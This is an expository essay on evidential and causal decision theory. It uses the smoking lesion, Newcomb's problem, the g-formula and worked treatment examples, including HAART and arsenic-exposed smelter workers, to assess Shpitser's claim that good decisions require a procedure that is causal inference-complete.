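# Causal inference-completeness as a test of decision theories

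## Causal graphs, interventions and two rules for choosing

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and preferences ought to choose. Its two best-known rules are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). EDT ranks acts by how well things can be expected to go given that the agent performs them, while CDT ranks them by how well things would go as a result. The rankings usually agree, because most acts that are correlated with good outcomes cause those outcomes. The rankings can differ when an act and an outcome are correlated for some other reason.

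Often the only evidence about an act is a record of what other people did and what happened to them. Causal inference, a field within statistics, studies how to work out from such a record what the act would bring about. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe it as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and note that it needs assumptions beyond those that suffice for studying associations. Causal inference-completeness is a standard for decision rules drawn from this field. A rule meets it if it gives the right answer to every solvable causal question, however complicated the causes. The statistician Ilya Shpitser used the idea against EDT in an online exchange. He argued that making good choices in complicated enough cases requires a procedure that can solve causal inference in general, so EDT must either fail in those cases or rebuild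 CDT under another name. Judging this argument requires a way of drawing causal relationships, a way of computing what an act would do, and exact statements of EDT and CDT.

### The smoking lesion as a causal graph

In the 1950s it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, tobacco companies promoted an alternative explanation, that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. The explanation was false, but philosophers kept it as a thought experiment called the smoking lesion. In it, a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. An agent likes smoking, cares much more about avoiding cancer, and does not know whether she has the lesion. The question is whether she should smoke.

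A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows in which an arrow means that one variable directly influences another. No chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The lesion story has three variables, lesion (L), smoking (S) and cancer (C), and two arrows, L → S and L → C. Leaving out the arrow S → C means that smoking has no direct effect on cancer. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, so S and C each have L as their only parent.

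To attach numbers to the graph, one can borrow the probabilities from a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* that has the same shape (there a potassium deficiency causes a woman both to eat bananas and to suffer migraines). One person in five has the lesion. Of those who have it, 90% smoke and 90% get cancer; of those who do not, 10% smoke and 10% get cancer. In a population of 1,000 people that matches these probabilities exactly, the counts are:

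| | Smokes, cancer | Smokes, no cancer | Does not smoke, cancer | Does not smoke, no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 162 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| No lesion | 8 | 72 | 72 | 648 |

Dividing each count by 1,000 gives the joint distribution, the probabilities of every combination of values of the recorded variables. The graph puts a constraint on it. For any three variables at all, the rules of probability allow one to write P(l, s, c) as P(l) · P(s | l) · P(c | l, s). Because no arrow runs from smoking to cancer, the last factor can drop its s:

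P(l, s, c) = P(l) · P(s | l) · P(c | l)

This is the factorisation along the graph, with one factor for each variable giving its probability conditional on its parents. The top left cell, for example, is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162. The s can be dropped because smoking gives no further information about cancer once we know whether someone has the lesion, as the table shows. Among people with the lesion, 162 of the 180 smokers and 18 of the 20 non-smokers get cancer, which is 90% in both groups. Among people without it, the rate is 10% in both groups.

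Across the whole population, the act and the outcome are strongly correlated because the lesion is a confounder, a common cause of both. This correlation can exist even if the act has no effect on the outcome. A hidden variable is one that influences the recorded variables but is not itself recorded. If no doctor had ever looked for the lesion, the two rows of the table would merge into one, with counts of 170, 90, 90 and 650. The lesion would still produce the correlation, but people studying the record could no longer compare patients with the same lesion status.

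### Seeing and setting

Suppose that a researcher picks someone from the population and sees that he smokes. Of the 260 smokers, 180 have the lesion, so the probability that he has it rises from 20% to about 69%. His probability of cancer is 170 out of 260, about 65%. For a non-smoker the same calculation gives a 3% probability of the lesion and a 12% probability of cancer. Written out, the probability of cancer given smoking is

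P(c | s) = Σ P(l | s) · P(c | l),

where the sum runs over the two values of l, lesion and no lesion. Cancer depends on the lesion in the same way for smokers and non-smokers. What changes between them is the weight P(l | s). Conditioning on an act reweights the causes of the act, and anything else that those causes influence shifts with them. The raw difference between smokers and non-smokers is for this reason a comparison of two differently composed groups, and Wang and colleagues write the association between any treatment and outcome in the same form, as a difference between averages over two unlike populations.

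Now suppose that an experimenter flips a coin for each of the 1,000 people and makes them smoke or abstain accordingly. The coin now determines who smokes, instead of the lesion. About one in five of those made to smoke has the lesion, the same as in the whole population, so smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion. Setting a variable from outside like this is called an intervention. The notation do(s), due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for setting the variable S to the value s in this way, which removes the influence of its usual causes. On the graph, the intervention cuts every arrow into S and leaves the other arrows alone. In the lesion graph, it removes L → S, and only L → C remains.

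Cutting the arrows has a counterpart in the arithmetic. The factor P(s | l) described how smoking came about in the ordinary course of things, and under the intervention it no longer applies, so one deletes it and keeps the rest. For a graph with every relevant variable on record, the general rule is the g-formula:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(a)) = the product of P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ) over every variable except those set by the intervention,

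where v₁ to vₙ are the values of the remaining variables, and any parent that the intervention sets takes its assigned value. Summing over the variables of no interest then leaves the probability of the outcome. James Robins introduced the formula in 1986, and according to Wang and colleagues other researchers later rediscovered it independently under other names. Applied to the lesion it gives

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

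The sum for do(not smoke) is the same, since S appears in neither of the remaining factors. Making someone smoke leaves the probability of cancer at 26%, whereas observing that someone smokes raises it to 65%.

The g-formula also works when the act has an effect. If we add an arrow S → C and let smoking raise the risk of cancer by five percentage points, to 95% with the lesion and 15% without it, the last factor becomes P(c | l, s). The formula then gives 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.31 for do(smoke) and 0.26 for do(not smoke), which recovers the five points. The raw cancer rates are about 70% for smokers and 12% for non-smokers, a gap of 58 points, which is much larger than the effect of smoking.

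All this assumes that the factors left after the deletion stay the same. In the smoking example, cancer must depend on the lesion in the same way whether people chose to smoke or were ordered to. This assumption is usually called modularity or autonomy. Wang and colleagues warn that it can fail, for instance when giving patients a treatment changes their behavior in ways the model omits.

P(c | do(s)) is the probability of c in a new distribution, which we compute from the original joint distribution using the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the notation misleading because it looks like an ordinary conditional probability. But do(s) is not an event in the original distribution, so no cell of the table counts the people on whom somebody intervened.

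An effect is identifiable when the causal graph and the joint distribution of the recorded variables together determine it, so that any two causal models sharing both give the effect the same value. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, explains that the g-formula identifies every effect when every variable in the graph is recorded. The formula's factors must be defined, so the record needs both smokers and non-smokers at each value of the lesion. Hidden variables make some effects unidentifiable and others identifiable only by more complicated formulas, which a general procedure, the ID algorithm, can find.

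### The two rules

Both decision rules score an act by an expected utility: list the possible outcomes, multiply the utility of each by a probability, and add up. They differ in the probability. EDT takes the ordinary conditional one,

EDT score of a = Σ P(outcome | a) · U(outcome),

and CDT, in the form that suits causal graphs, takes the probability under an intervention,

CDT score of a = Σ P(outcome | do(a)) · U(outcome).

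Here an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, including the pleasure of smoking. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the would-be smoker a utility of 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for smoking with cancer and −10 for cancer without smoking. Smoking raises her utility by one whether or not she has cancer, and cancer lowers it by ten whether or not she smokes. With the probabilities from the table, the scores are as follows.

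| | Probability of cancer used by EDT | EDT score | Probability of cancer used by CDT | CDT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.65 | −5.5 | 0.26 | −1.6 |
| Do not smoke | 0.12 | −1.2 | 0.26 | −2.6 |

EDT recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking. The CDT scores differ only by the one unit she gains from smoking, because her choice affects nothing else in this graph.

These are the verdicts of the rules applied naively. In naive EDT, the agent adopts the population frequencies, unaltered, as her own probabilities. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, reserves the term "naive EDT" for versions that use evidential probabilities uncritically in this way. Many defenders of EDT reject this step, most famously with the tickle defence, which holds that the agent has already learned from her own craving anything she could learn from her act. Naive CDT makes its own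 assumption, that the agent's choice counts as an intervention and so cuts the arrow from the lesion to her smoking at the moment of decision.

CDT is older than its formulation with do. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* credits Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour with proposing, in 1994, that the theory be understood in terms of interventions. The earliest version used counterfactuals. It replaced P(outcome | a) with the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do a, the outcome would follow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this version to a letter Robert Stalnaker wrote in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. It has difficulty with acts whose outcomes are a matter of chance. Before a coin toss, it may be true neither that the coin would land heads nor that it would land tails,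 and then the probabilities of the two conditionals need not add up to one.

Brian Skyrms avoided such conditionals. His version lists the possible states of everything outside the agent's influence, calculates the act's expected utility in each state, and averages the results using the states' unconditional probabilities. In the smoking lesion, the relevant states are lesion and no lesion, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Skyrms's sum then has the same terms as the g-formula and gives the same values, −1.6 and −2.6. David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), averaged in a similar way over hypotheses about how what the agent cares about depends causally on her acts, and suggested that the competing versions had more in common than they appeared to. According to Vassend, most philosophers now treat them as equivalent, although Pearl is less sure.

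The other standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding £1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. The night before, a very reliable predictor put £1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and left it empty otherwise. If the agent is 95% confident in the prediction and values money in proportion to its amount, EDT scores taking one box at 950,000 and taking both at 51,000, so it recommends taking one. CDT evaluates the choice under do(a), where it has no effect on what the predictor has already done. The million is then equally likely to be there either way, so CDT recommends taking both boxes for the extra £1,000.

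## The claim, and why the data alone cannot settle the choice

The exchange in which Shpitser made his claim also began with Newcomb's problem. In December 2013 a user called pallas posted the essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Pallas recommends evidential reasoning for Newcomb's problem and several related problems. In the problem that gives the essay its title, a soda that the agent drank earlier has already determined whether she receives a million dollars, and people who drank the winning soda tend to choose chocolate ice cream. Choosing vanilla pays a thousand dollars. Pallas would choose chocolate, because that choice is evidence that the agent will receive the million.

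In his first comment, Shpitser renewed his open invitation to any user of EDT to solve a problem about HIV drugs. He said that EDT could not recover all of causal inference without being isomorphic to CDT, meaning that it would have the same structure under other names. Pallas replied that the essay did not endorse plain EDT, and that it was a straw man to suppose that evidential reasoning must either give foolish answers or copy CDT. Shpitser then said that EDT already fails on ordinary problems, such as whether to give patients a drug based on an observational study, in which researchers record treatments that they did not assign. He wrote that there was no limit to how complicated he could make the graphs in such problems, and that for these "getting the right answer entails having a procedure that is 'causal inference'-complete". He doubted that anyone using EDT was close to having such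 a procedure, and thought that anyone who did have it was "just reinventing CDT with a different language". He had looked for a satisfactory evidential answer at a workshop with the researcher Paul Christiano and others, without much success, though he granted that they had not spent long on it.

This is a dilemma for EDT. If its defenders use only the conditional probabilities from the records, Shpitser says, they will sometimes give patients the wrong treatment. If they add enough causal information and methods to choose correctly every time, they will be computing P(outcome | do(a)) in their own notation.

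Shpitser put the argument into a single sentence. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Different causal graphs can share one joint distribution. The hospital example below proves this.
2. The right act can differ between graphs that share a joint distribution. The same example proves this too, although the section on the evidential reply asks whether an agent's evidence about her own act has to come from such a distribution.
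3. No finite list of patches, each a fixed formula for one kind of graph, covers all graphs. The next section tries out the simplest patches, and the section on the general procedure takes up what lies beyond them.
4. So a rule that picks the right act on every graph contains a general procedure for working out effects. The section on whether choosing well requires knowing the effects tests this step.

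Even if all four hold, they establish only part of the dilemma, because they lead only to a rule that contains a general procedure for causal inference. To conclude that this rule is CDT, one must also assume that anyone who uses causal inference to choose is a causal decision theorist. Some of Shpitser's opponents denied this, arguing that inference is not part of a decision theory's role. Their objection belongs with the attempts to write causal inference as conditional probability.

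### One table, two graphs

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients. Each record shows whether the patient had the treatment (A), whether she had a certain condition (C), and whether she died (Y).

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition, treated | 450 | 297 | 66% |
| Condition, not treated | 50 | 46 | 92% |
| No condition, treated | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| No condition, not treated | 450 | 54 | 12% |

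A new patient arrives from the same population. Her doctor knows nothing else about her and wants only to keep her alive. Should he treat her?

Of the 500 treated patients, 300 (60%) died, compared with 100 (20%) of the 500 untreated patients, so the treatment looks harmful overall. But the treated died less often than the untreated both among patients with the condition and among patients without it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Whether the doctor should go by the overall rates or the rates within each group depends on how patients came to have the condition.

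Suppose first that C is an illness that patients had on arrival, and that doctors mostly treated the ill. The graph then has the arrows C → A, C → Y and A → Y, and C is a confounder. To find the effect of treating, the g-formula drops the factor P(a | c), which described the doctors' habits, and keeps the share of ill patients at one half:

P(death | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.36

P(death | do(withhold)) = 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.52

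The doctor should treat.

Now suppose that C is a complication, such as internal bleeding, which the treatment often brings on. The first arrow turns round, and the graph is A → C, C → Y and A → Y. Nothing in this graph influences A, so the g-formula drops only P(a). It keeps P(c | a), because the complication depends on the treatment whether or not anyone intervenes:

P(death | do(treat)) = 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.60

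P(death | do(withhold)) = 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.20

The doctor should withhold the treatment. It still lowers the death rate among patients with the complication and among those without it, but it causes the complication in most patients who take it.

Both graphs fit the table exactly. The joint distribution factorises as P(c) · P(a | c) · P(y | a, c) under the first graph and as P(a) · P(c | a) · P(y | a, c) under the second. The last factor is the same in each, and the other two multiply to P(a, c) either way. For treated patients who had the condition and died, both products are 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.297, which matches the 297 deaths in the first row. These two graphs would fit any table with three such columns, because each has an arrow between every pair of variables. The lesion graph of the previous section had no arrow from smoking to cancer, so some tables would not fit it.

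A rule that uses only the joint distribution must therefore recommend the same act in both hospitals, and that act is wrong in one of them. Naive EDT compares a death rate of 60% with treatment to 20% without, so it withholds treatment in both. This is correct where C is a complication, but where C is a prior illness it raises the death rate from 36% to 52%. A rule that always averages over the groups compares 36% with treatment to 52% without, so it treats in both. This is correct where C is a prior illness, but where C is a complication it raises the death rate from 20% to 60%. In each hospital, tossing a coin for each patient does worse than the best act.

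Calling an act "right" because of its effect does not take CDT for granted here, because the standard does not depend on any decision theory. If C is a prior illness, about 36 in every hundred new patients will die if the hospital treats them all, and about 52 will die if it treats none. A defender of EDT who wants patients to live has no reason to prefer the second outcome. But she can dispute that EDT obliges her to use the 60% and 20% from the old records when she thinks about a new patient.

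More records of the same kind would not help either. The two models give every possible patient record the same probability, so observing more patients cannot change p, the doctor's probability that C is a prior illness rather than a complication. Per hundred patients, treating saves 16 lives if C is a prior illness and causes 40 more deaths if it is a complication, so he should treat only if 0.16p is greater than 0.40(1 − p), that is, if p exceeds about 0.71. He has to get p from some other source. He might, for example, ask a colleague whether staff diagnosed the condition before or after the treatment.

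Knowing the order of events settles this example but not every example. In the previous section's smoking example, if the lesion is unrecorded, the hidden lesion fully explains the smokers' higher cancer rate, but so does a graph with the single arrow S → C, in which smoking raises the risk of cancer from 12% to 65%. Smoking comes before cancer in both graphs, so the order of events doesn't show which is true. With that section's utilities, the agent should smoke if the lesion graph is true and abstain if the S → C graph is true.

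### Chains, and how general the problem is

Causal models are observationally equivalent when they give the recorded variables the same joint distribution. Shpitser's example is a pair of chains, a → b → c and a ← b ← c. In a comment collected in *All of IlyaShpitser's Comments + Replies*, he used it to argue against the proposal that an EDT agent will decide as a CDT agent does once she finds a causal structure that reflects her statistical beliefs. He pointed out that both chains reflect the same statistical beliefs.

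Unlike the two hospital graphs, the chains do restrict the data. No arrow joins a and c directly, so once b is known, a gives no further information about c. A record in which it did would refute both chains at once. But no record can favour one over the other, since their factorisations are equal:

P(a) · P(b | a) · P(c | b) = P(a, b) · P(b, c) / P(b) = P(c) · P(b | c) · P(a | b)

Intervening on a distinguishes the two chains. In the first chain, setting a changes c, and P(c | do(a)) equals P(c | a). In the second, setting a cuts the arrow from b to a and does not affect c, so P(c | do(a)) is just P(c). Suppose a is a heater, b the temperature of the room and c the reading on a thermometer. Switching on the heater raises the reading. If instead a is the reading and c the heater, pushing up the thermometer's needle does not switch on the heater. An agent who wants c to be high should pay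 to change a only in the first case.

Christiano answered that the graph should also include the agent's decision. This turns the first chain into decision → a → b → c and the second into decision → a ← b ← c, and in his view an agent who accepts one of these graphs does not believe the same things as an agent who accepts the other. He is right about the graphs, since the decision correlates with c in the first and is independent of both b and c in the second. Graphs that are observationally equivalent over one set of variables may no longer be equivalent when a variable is added. To distinguish these two graphs, however, the data would have to include decisions that varied independently of everything else that influences a. A randomised trial supplies such data, but the hospital's records do not. An agent may still have beliefs about her own decision that come from somewhere other than the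 records, and the evidential reply depends on such beliefs.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that these examples are not unlucky exceptions. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns structural causal models, which contain more detail than causal graphs. A structural causal model has a probability distribution over unrecorded background factors and, for each recorded variable, a function that determines its value from those factors and other recorded variables. From one model we can compute three layers of facts. The first layer contains the probabilities of what we observe, the second contains the probabilities of what would happen under interventions, and the third contains the probabilities of counterfactuals, such as the probability that a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it.

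*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) defines what it means for a lower layer to settle a higher one. The higher layer collapses to the lower, relative to a given model, if every model that agrees with the given one on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher. In the hospital example the second layer does not collapse to the first, because the two models agree on all observations but disagree about do(treat). According to the theorem, the models for which any such collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, which is what people mean when they say that lower layers almost never determine higher ones. Measure generalises length and area, so a set of measure zero takes up no room in the space of models, just as a single point takes up none of the length of a line. We cannot infer from this how often collapse occurs in the problems that doctors actually meet, because nobody draws those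 problems at random from the space of all models.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that, without assumptions, the joint distribution never determines all the interventional distributions, so the "almost" is unnecessary for the step from observations to interventions. The only exceptional models are those in which the interventional distributions determine the counterfactual ones.

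The first step has no exceptions, because even a record without any correlation is compatible with an effect. Suppose half of all patients take a drug and 50% die in each group. Perhaps the drug does nothing. Or perhaps a hidden trait decides who takes it. Everyone with the trait takes the drug, which doesn't change their risk of death, and everyone without the trait avoids the drug and would certainly die from taking it. The record would be the same, but giving the drug to everyone would raise the death rate to 75%. For any record, one can posit a hidden factor perfectly correlated with the act, and then assume anything about the combinations of factor and act that never occurred.

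The problem also arises without chance. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes finite, deterministic cases in which models share the same history but differ about interventions. Its aim is to measure how much is needed beyond the observations to tell the models apart.

All of these results concern inference without assumptions, but in practice researchers make assumptions. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, describe the usual method as deducing a conclusion about an effect from causal assumptions and data. In the hospital example, the assumption is the direction of one arrow, and once that is given, the effect can be found by arithmetic.

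### Three meanings of "complete"

Shpitser did not define "causal inference-complete", and the word "complete" has at least three uses he might have had in mind. The strictest comes from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it. For the NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, the translation must also be fast, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

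"AI-complete" is a loose joke on this. People use it for tasks, such as perfect translation between languages, that they believe would take human-like general intelligence. They don't define the class or prove that other tasks reduce to these. Shpitser's quotation marks around "causal inference", and the forum he was writing for, suggest that he was playing on this expression.

Statisticians and logicians also call a method complete if it solves every case that any method could solve. In *long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), a thread on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, one contributor explained that, given a set of assumptions and a causal question, a complete procedure removes confounding bias if and only if those assumptions make it possible. The ID algorithm is complete in this sense because it returns a formula for every identifiable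 effect.

The argument against EDT needs the sense of "complete" that applies to methods, since Shpitser was describing a procedure. He was also objecting to wrong answers, not slow ones. A rule that took a thousand years to reach the right treatment for every graph would be useless in a hospital, but it would not be a counterexample to EDT's critics or its defenders. Computational difficulty would also be a weak objection to EDT in particular. Mossé and colleagues prove that reasoning about causal probabilities belongs to the same complexity class as reasoning about ordinary ones, so a rule that relies on ordinary probabilities does not gain a complexity advantage by avoiding causes. The "AI-complete" sense is too vague to support an argument that EDT must fail somewhere.

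Translation, one element of the computer scientists' meaning, is still necessary. Shpitser said that getting the right answer *entails* having the procedure. To show this, one would have to translate any question about an effect into a decision, or a series of decisions, that would reveal the answer. The translation need not be fast, but it is not obvious that one always exists, because the doctor in the example needed to know only which of two death rates was lower, not what either rate was.

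A method's completeness also depends on what information it receives. If the graph and the data don't determine an effect, failing to find it isn't a fault in EDT or any other rule. The test also reveals very little about rules that receive only data, because without assumptions hardly any question about effects has a solution, and a procedure that always answered "not enough information" would be close to complete. Shpitser avoided this difficulty in the treatment problems he posed in the same exchange by stipulating both the correct graph and the correct distribution. He then asked for a rule that would derive the right prescription from them without using causal vocabulary.

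## Four treatment decisions that each defeat a simpler rule

Shpitser posed four of these treatment problems. In each one, researchers have a large set of patient records, and a new patient arrives from the same population. Her doctor learns nothing else about her before he decides, and he wants only to keep her alive or free of disease. Shpitser solves each problem with a formula built from probabilities read off the records, but the formula that solves one problem fails on the next. He gave no figures, so the ones below are invented.

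### A randomised trial

In the first problem, researchers draw lots to decide which half of the patients gets a drug. A records whether a patient got the drug and Y whether she died, and the graph is A → Y. Shpitser's rule is to give the drug if and only if

P(death | A = 1) < P(death | A = 0).

Suppose 150 of the 500 treated patients die, and 200 of the 500 untreated. The rule compares the death rates, 30% and 40%, so the doctor gives the drug. An even simpler rule would be to give the drug if most treated patients survive. This would lead to the same decision here, but it would also favor a drug that raised the death rate from 10% to 30%.

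Comparing the two rates is right because treatment was assigned only by lot. Nothing that affects survival could also have affected treatment, so any systematic difference between the groups comes from the drug. The g-formula deletes P(a) from the joint distribution P(a) · P(y | a), which leaves the ordinary conditional probability P(y | a). Naive EDT and CDT therefore use the same probabilities and recommend the same choice.

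### A recorded confounder

In the second problem, doctors decide who gets the drug, and they go by the vital signs in each patient's file. If C stands for those vitals, the graph has the arrows C → A, C → Y and A → Y. The rule is now to give the drug if and only if

Σ P(death | A = 1, c) · P(c) < Σ P(death | A = 0, c) · P(c),

where both sums run over the values of c.

If doctors mostly treat the sickest patients, the raw death rates are misleading, as in the previous section's hospital table, where C was a prior illness.

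Shpitser's formula avoids this by comparing patients whose files are alike. The doctors used only the files to choose treatments, so among such patients, who got the drug is unrelated to who was already likely to survive, and any difference in death rates must be due to the drug. The new patient's vitals are unknown, so her doctor weights each group's death rate by the group's share of the population. He uses the same weights for both options, because the drug cannot change what her vitals were before she took it. Shpitser noted that this problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion.

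Averaging gave the wrong answer in the hospital where C was a complication of the treatment. Averaging only over variables that came before the treatment gives the right answer in both hospitals, but this rule assumes that each recorded variable came either before or after the treatment.

### Treatment in two stages

The third problem violates that assumption. Shpitser's version, from elsewhere in his LessWrong debates, concerns HAART (highly active antiretroviral therapy), a combination of drugs against HIV. Researchers draw lots to decide who starts treatment immediately (A0 = 1) and who does not (A0 = 0). Later, doctors record whether each patient's vitals are poor (C = 1) or good (C = 0), and use this to decide whether to treat the patient in a second stage (A1). Finally, the researchers record who has died (Y). The graph has arrows from A0 to C and A1, from C to A1, and from all three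 to Y.

C is a confounder for the second stage, because it influences both A1 and death, but it is also an effect of the first stage. Under the proviso about time, the doctor has to average over C to assess A1 and ignore C to assess A0, yet he has to choose both together.

Suppose there are 2,000 patients, 1,000 in each arm of the first stage. Vitals turn out poor in 20% of those who start immediately and in 80% of the others. Doctors then treat 90% of the patients with poor vitals and 10% of those with good vitals.

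| First stage | Vitals | Second stage | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | Poor | Treated | 180 | 99 | 55% |
| Treated | Poor | Untreated | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Treated | Good | Treated | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| Treated | Good | Untreated | 720 | 180 | 25% |
| Untreated | Poor | Treated | 720 | 360 | 50% |
| Untreated | Poor | Untreated | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Untreated | Good | Treated | 20 | 2 | 10% |
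| Untreated | Good | Untreated | 180 | 36 | 20% |

The new patient's doctor must choose one of four plans. Write (1, 0) for the plan that treats in the first stage only, and the others likewise. The raw death rates pool the patients with poor and good vitals under each plan:

- (1, 1): (99 + 12) / 260 = 0.43
- (1, 0): (15 + 180) / 740 = 0.26
- (0, 1): (360 + 2) / 740 = 0.49
- (0, 0): (56 + 36) / 260 = 0.35

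They favour (1, 0). Shpitser said that EDT makes an even coarser comparison, between patients who always got the drug and patients who never did. On these figures, that is 0.43 for the first group and 0.35 for the second, so a doctor who followed it would withhold HAART altogether.

The raw rates are misleading because the doctors gave the second stage mostly to patients with poor vitals. These patients were 20% of those who started immediately, but they made up 69% of those who went on to the second stage (180 of 260) and 3% of those who did not (20 of 740). The plan (1, 0) looks good mainly because most of the patients whose treatment the doctors stopped were already doing well.

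Now try the formula from the second problem. Half of all 2,000 patients had poor vitals, so each level of C gets a weight of one half:

- (1, 1): 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.35
- (1, 0): 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.50
- (0, 1): 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30
- (0, 0): 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.45

This favours (0, 1), which skips the first stage. Any other weights would also favour it, as long as they were the same for every plan, because (0, 1) has the lowest death rate in the table at both levels of C (50% among patients with poor vitals and 10% among patients with good vitals). The main benefit of starting immediately is that fewer patients end up with poor vitals, and comparing patients with the same vitals leaves that benefit out.

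The weights have to depend on the plan. Along the graph, the joint distribution is

P(a0) · P(c | a0) · P(a1 | a0, c) · P(y | a0, c, a1).

A plan sets both A0 and A1, so the g-formula deletes the factors P(a0) and P(a1 | a0, c). This leaves Shpitser's solution, which is to choose the plan with the smallest

P(death | do(a0, a1)) = Σ P(death | a0, c, a1) · P(c | a0).

For patients who start immediately the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and for the others they are 0.8 and 0.2:

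- (1, 1): 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.23
- (1, 0): 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35
- (0, 1): 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42
- (0, 0): 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60

The doctor should treat in both stages. Compared with that policy, going by the raw rates would lead to 12 more deaths per hundred patients, and averaging with common weights would lead to 19 more. Always treating would cut the death rate from 60% to 23%, even though it looked worse than never treating in the raw records.

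One defender of EDT answered that a doctor at the second stage will have seen the vitals and can condition on them, which is a version of the evidential reply. With these figures, seeing the vitals would not change the second decision, because treatment lowers the death rate at both levels of C.

### Why a hidden cause of vitals and death does no harm

Shpitser allowed the third problem to contain a hidden variable U that influences both C and Y. A patient's underlying frailty might worsen her vitals and also make her more likely to die. One might expect this to ruin the calculation, since nobody recorded U. If U were on record, the g-formula would give

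P(y | do(a0, a1)) = Σ P(u) · P(c | a0, u) · P(y | a0, c, a1, u),

summing over both u and c. Two facts about the graph make U disappear. Lots decided A0, so frailty is equally common in both arms, and P(u) · P(c | a0, u) equals P(c | a0) · P(u | a0, c). And the doctors chose A1 by looking only at A0 and C. Among patients who match on those two, the choice of A1 carries no further information about frailty, so P(u | a0, c) equals P(u | a0, c, a1). Summing over u then turns the last factor into P(y | a0, c, a1), which anyone can read off the records, and the formula is the same as before.

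U does change what the rows of the table mean. At every combination of vitals and second-stage treatment, the death rate was five percentage points higher among patients who started immediately, but this gap could exist even if early treatment does no direct harm. Suppose half of all patients are frail. With early treatment, 30% of the frail and 10% of the robust have poor vitals; without it, 90% and 70% do. These figures average to the 20% and 80% in the records. Among patients with poor vitals, 75% of the early starters are frail, compared with 56% of the others. Among patients with good vitals, the shares are 44% and 25%. If frailty raises the risk of death by about 27 percentage points, it accounts for the whole five-point gap at both levels of vitals.

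In this version early treatment has no direct effect on death, but treating in both stages still leads to a death rate of 23%. The g-formula gives the right total but doesn't identify which route the effect takes. It would fail if the doctors had responded to signs of frailty not recorded in the file, such as a patient looking ill, because A1 would then carry information about U.

### Smelter workers and men with HIV

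According to Shpitser, even causal inference researchers got problems like the HAART case wrong until the late 1980s. The method that solves them comes from Robins's 1986 paper, *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, which considers workers exposed to a harmful substance over many years. Ill workers tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure. Employment status therefore corresponds to C. It predicts death and determines later exposure, and it also depends on earlier exposure if the substance makes people ill enough to quit.

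Robins illustrated the danger with an imaginary plant in which the exposure has no effect on mortality. Among workers with high total exposure, 60 out of 200 die, compared with 160 out of 400 with moderate exposure and 100 out of 200 with low exposure. The death rate falls from 50% to 30% as exposure rises because healthy workers stay on the job longer and accumulate more exposure. If we compare workers by the jobs they started in, 160 out of 400 die in each group, and the exposure no longer appears protective.

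He solved this by treating the records as if they came from a double-blind randomised trial whose files had lost the column showing each subject's assigned treatment. He proved that one can still work out how mortality depends on the assignment. When he applied the method to copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, he found that arsenic raised lung cancer mortality and overall mortality, which the standard methods had failed to detect.

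Keil and Richardson (2016), in *Reassessing the Link between Airborne Arsenic Exposure among Anaconda Copper Smelter Workers*, applied the g-formula to data on 8,014 men from a Montana smelter. They estimated that removing arsenic from the workplace would have prevented 22 deaths by age 70 for every 1,000 workers (95% confidence interval 10 to 35). Only 4 of the 22 would have been deaths from respiratory cancer, although lung cancer is the harm earlier studies had most consistently linked to inhaled arsenic. Recent exposure strongly predicted leaving work, so adjusting for employment in a regression could not have removed the bias. The estimate depends on a model of how risk varies with dose, because the cohort contained no unexposed workers.

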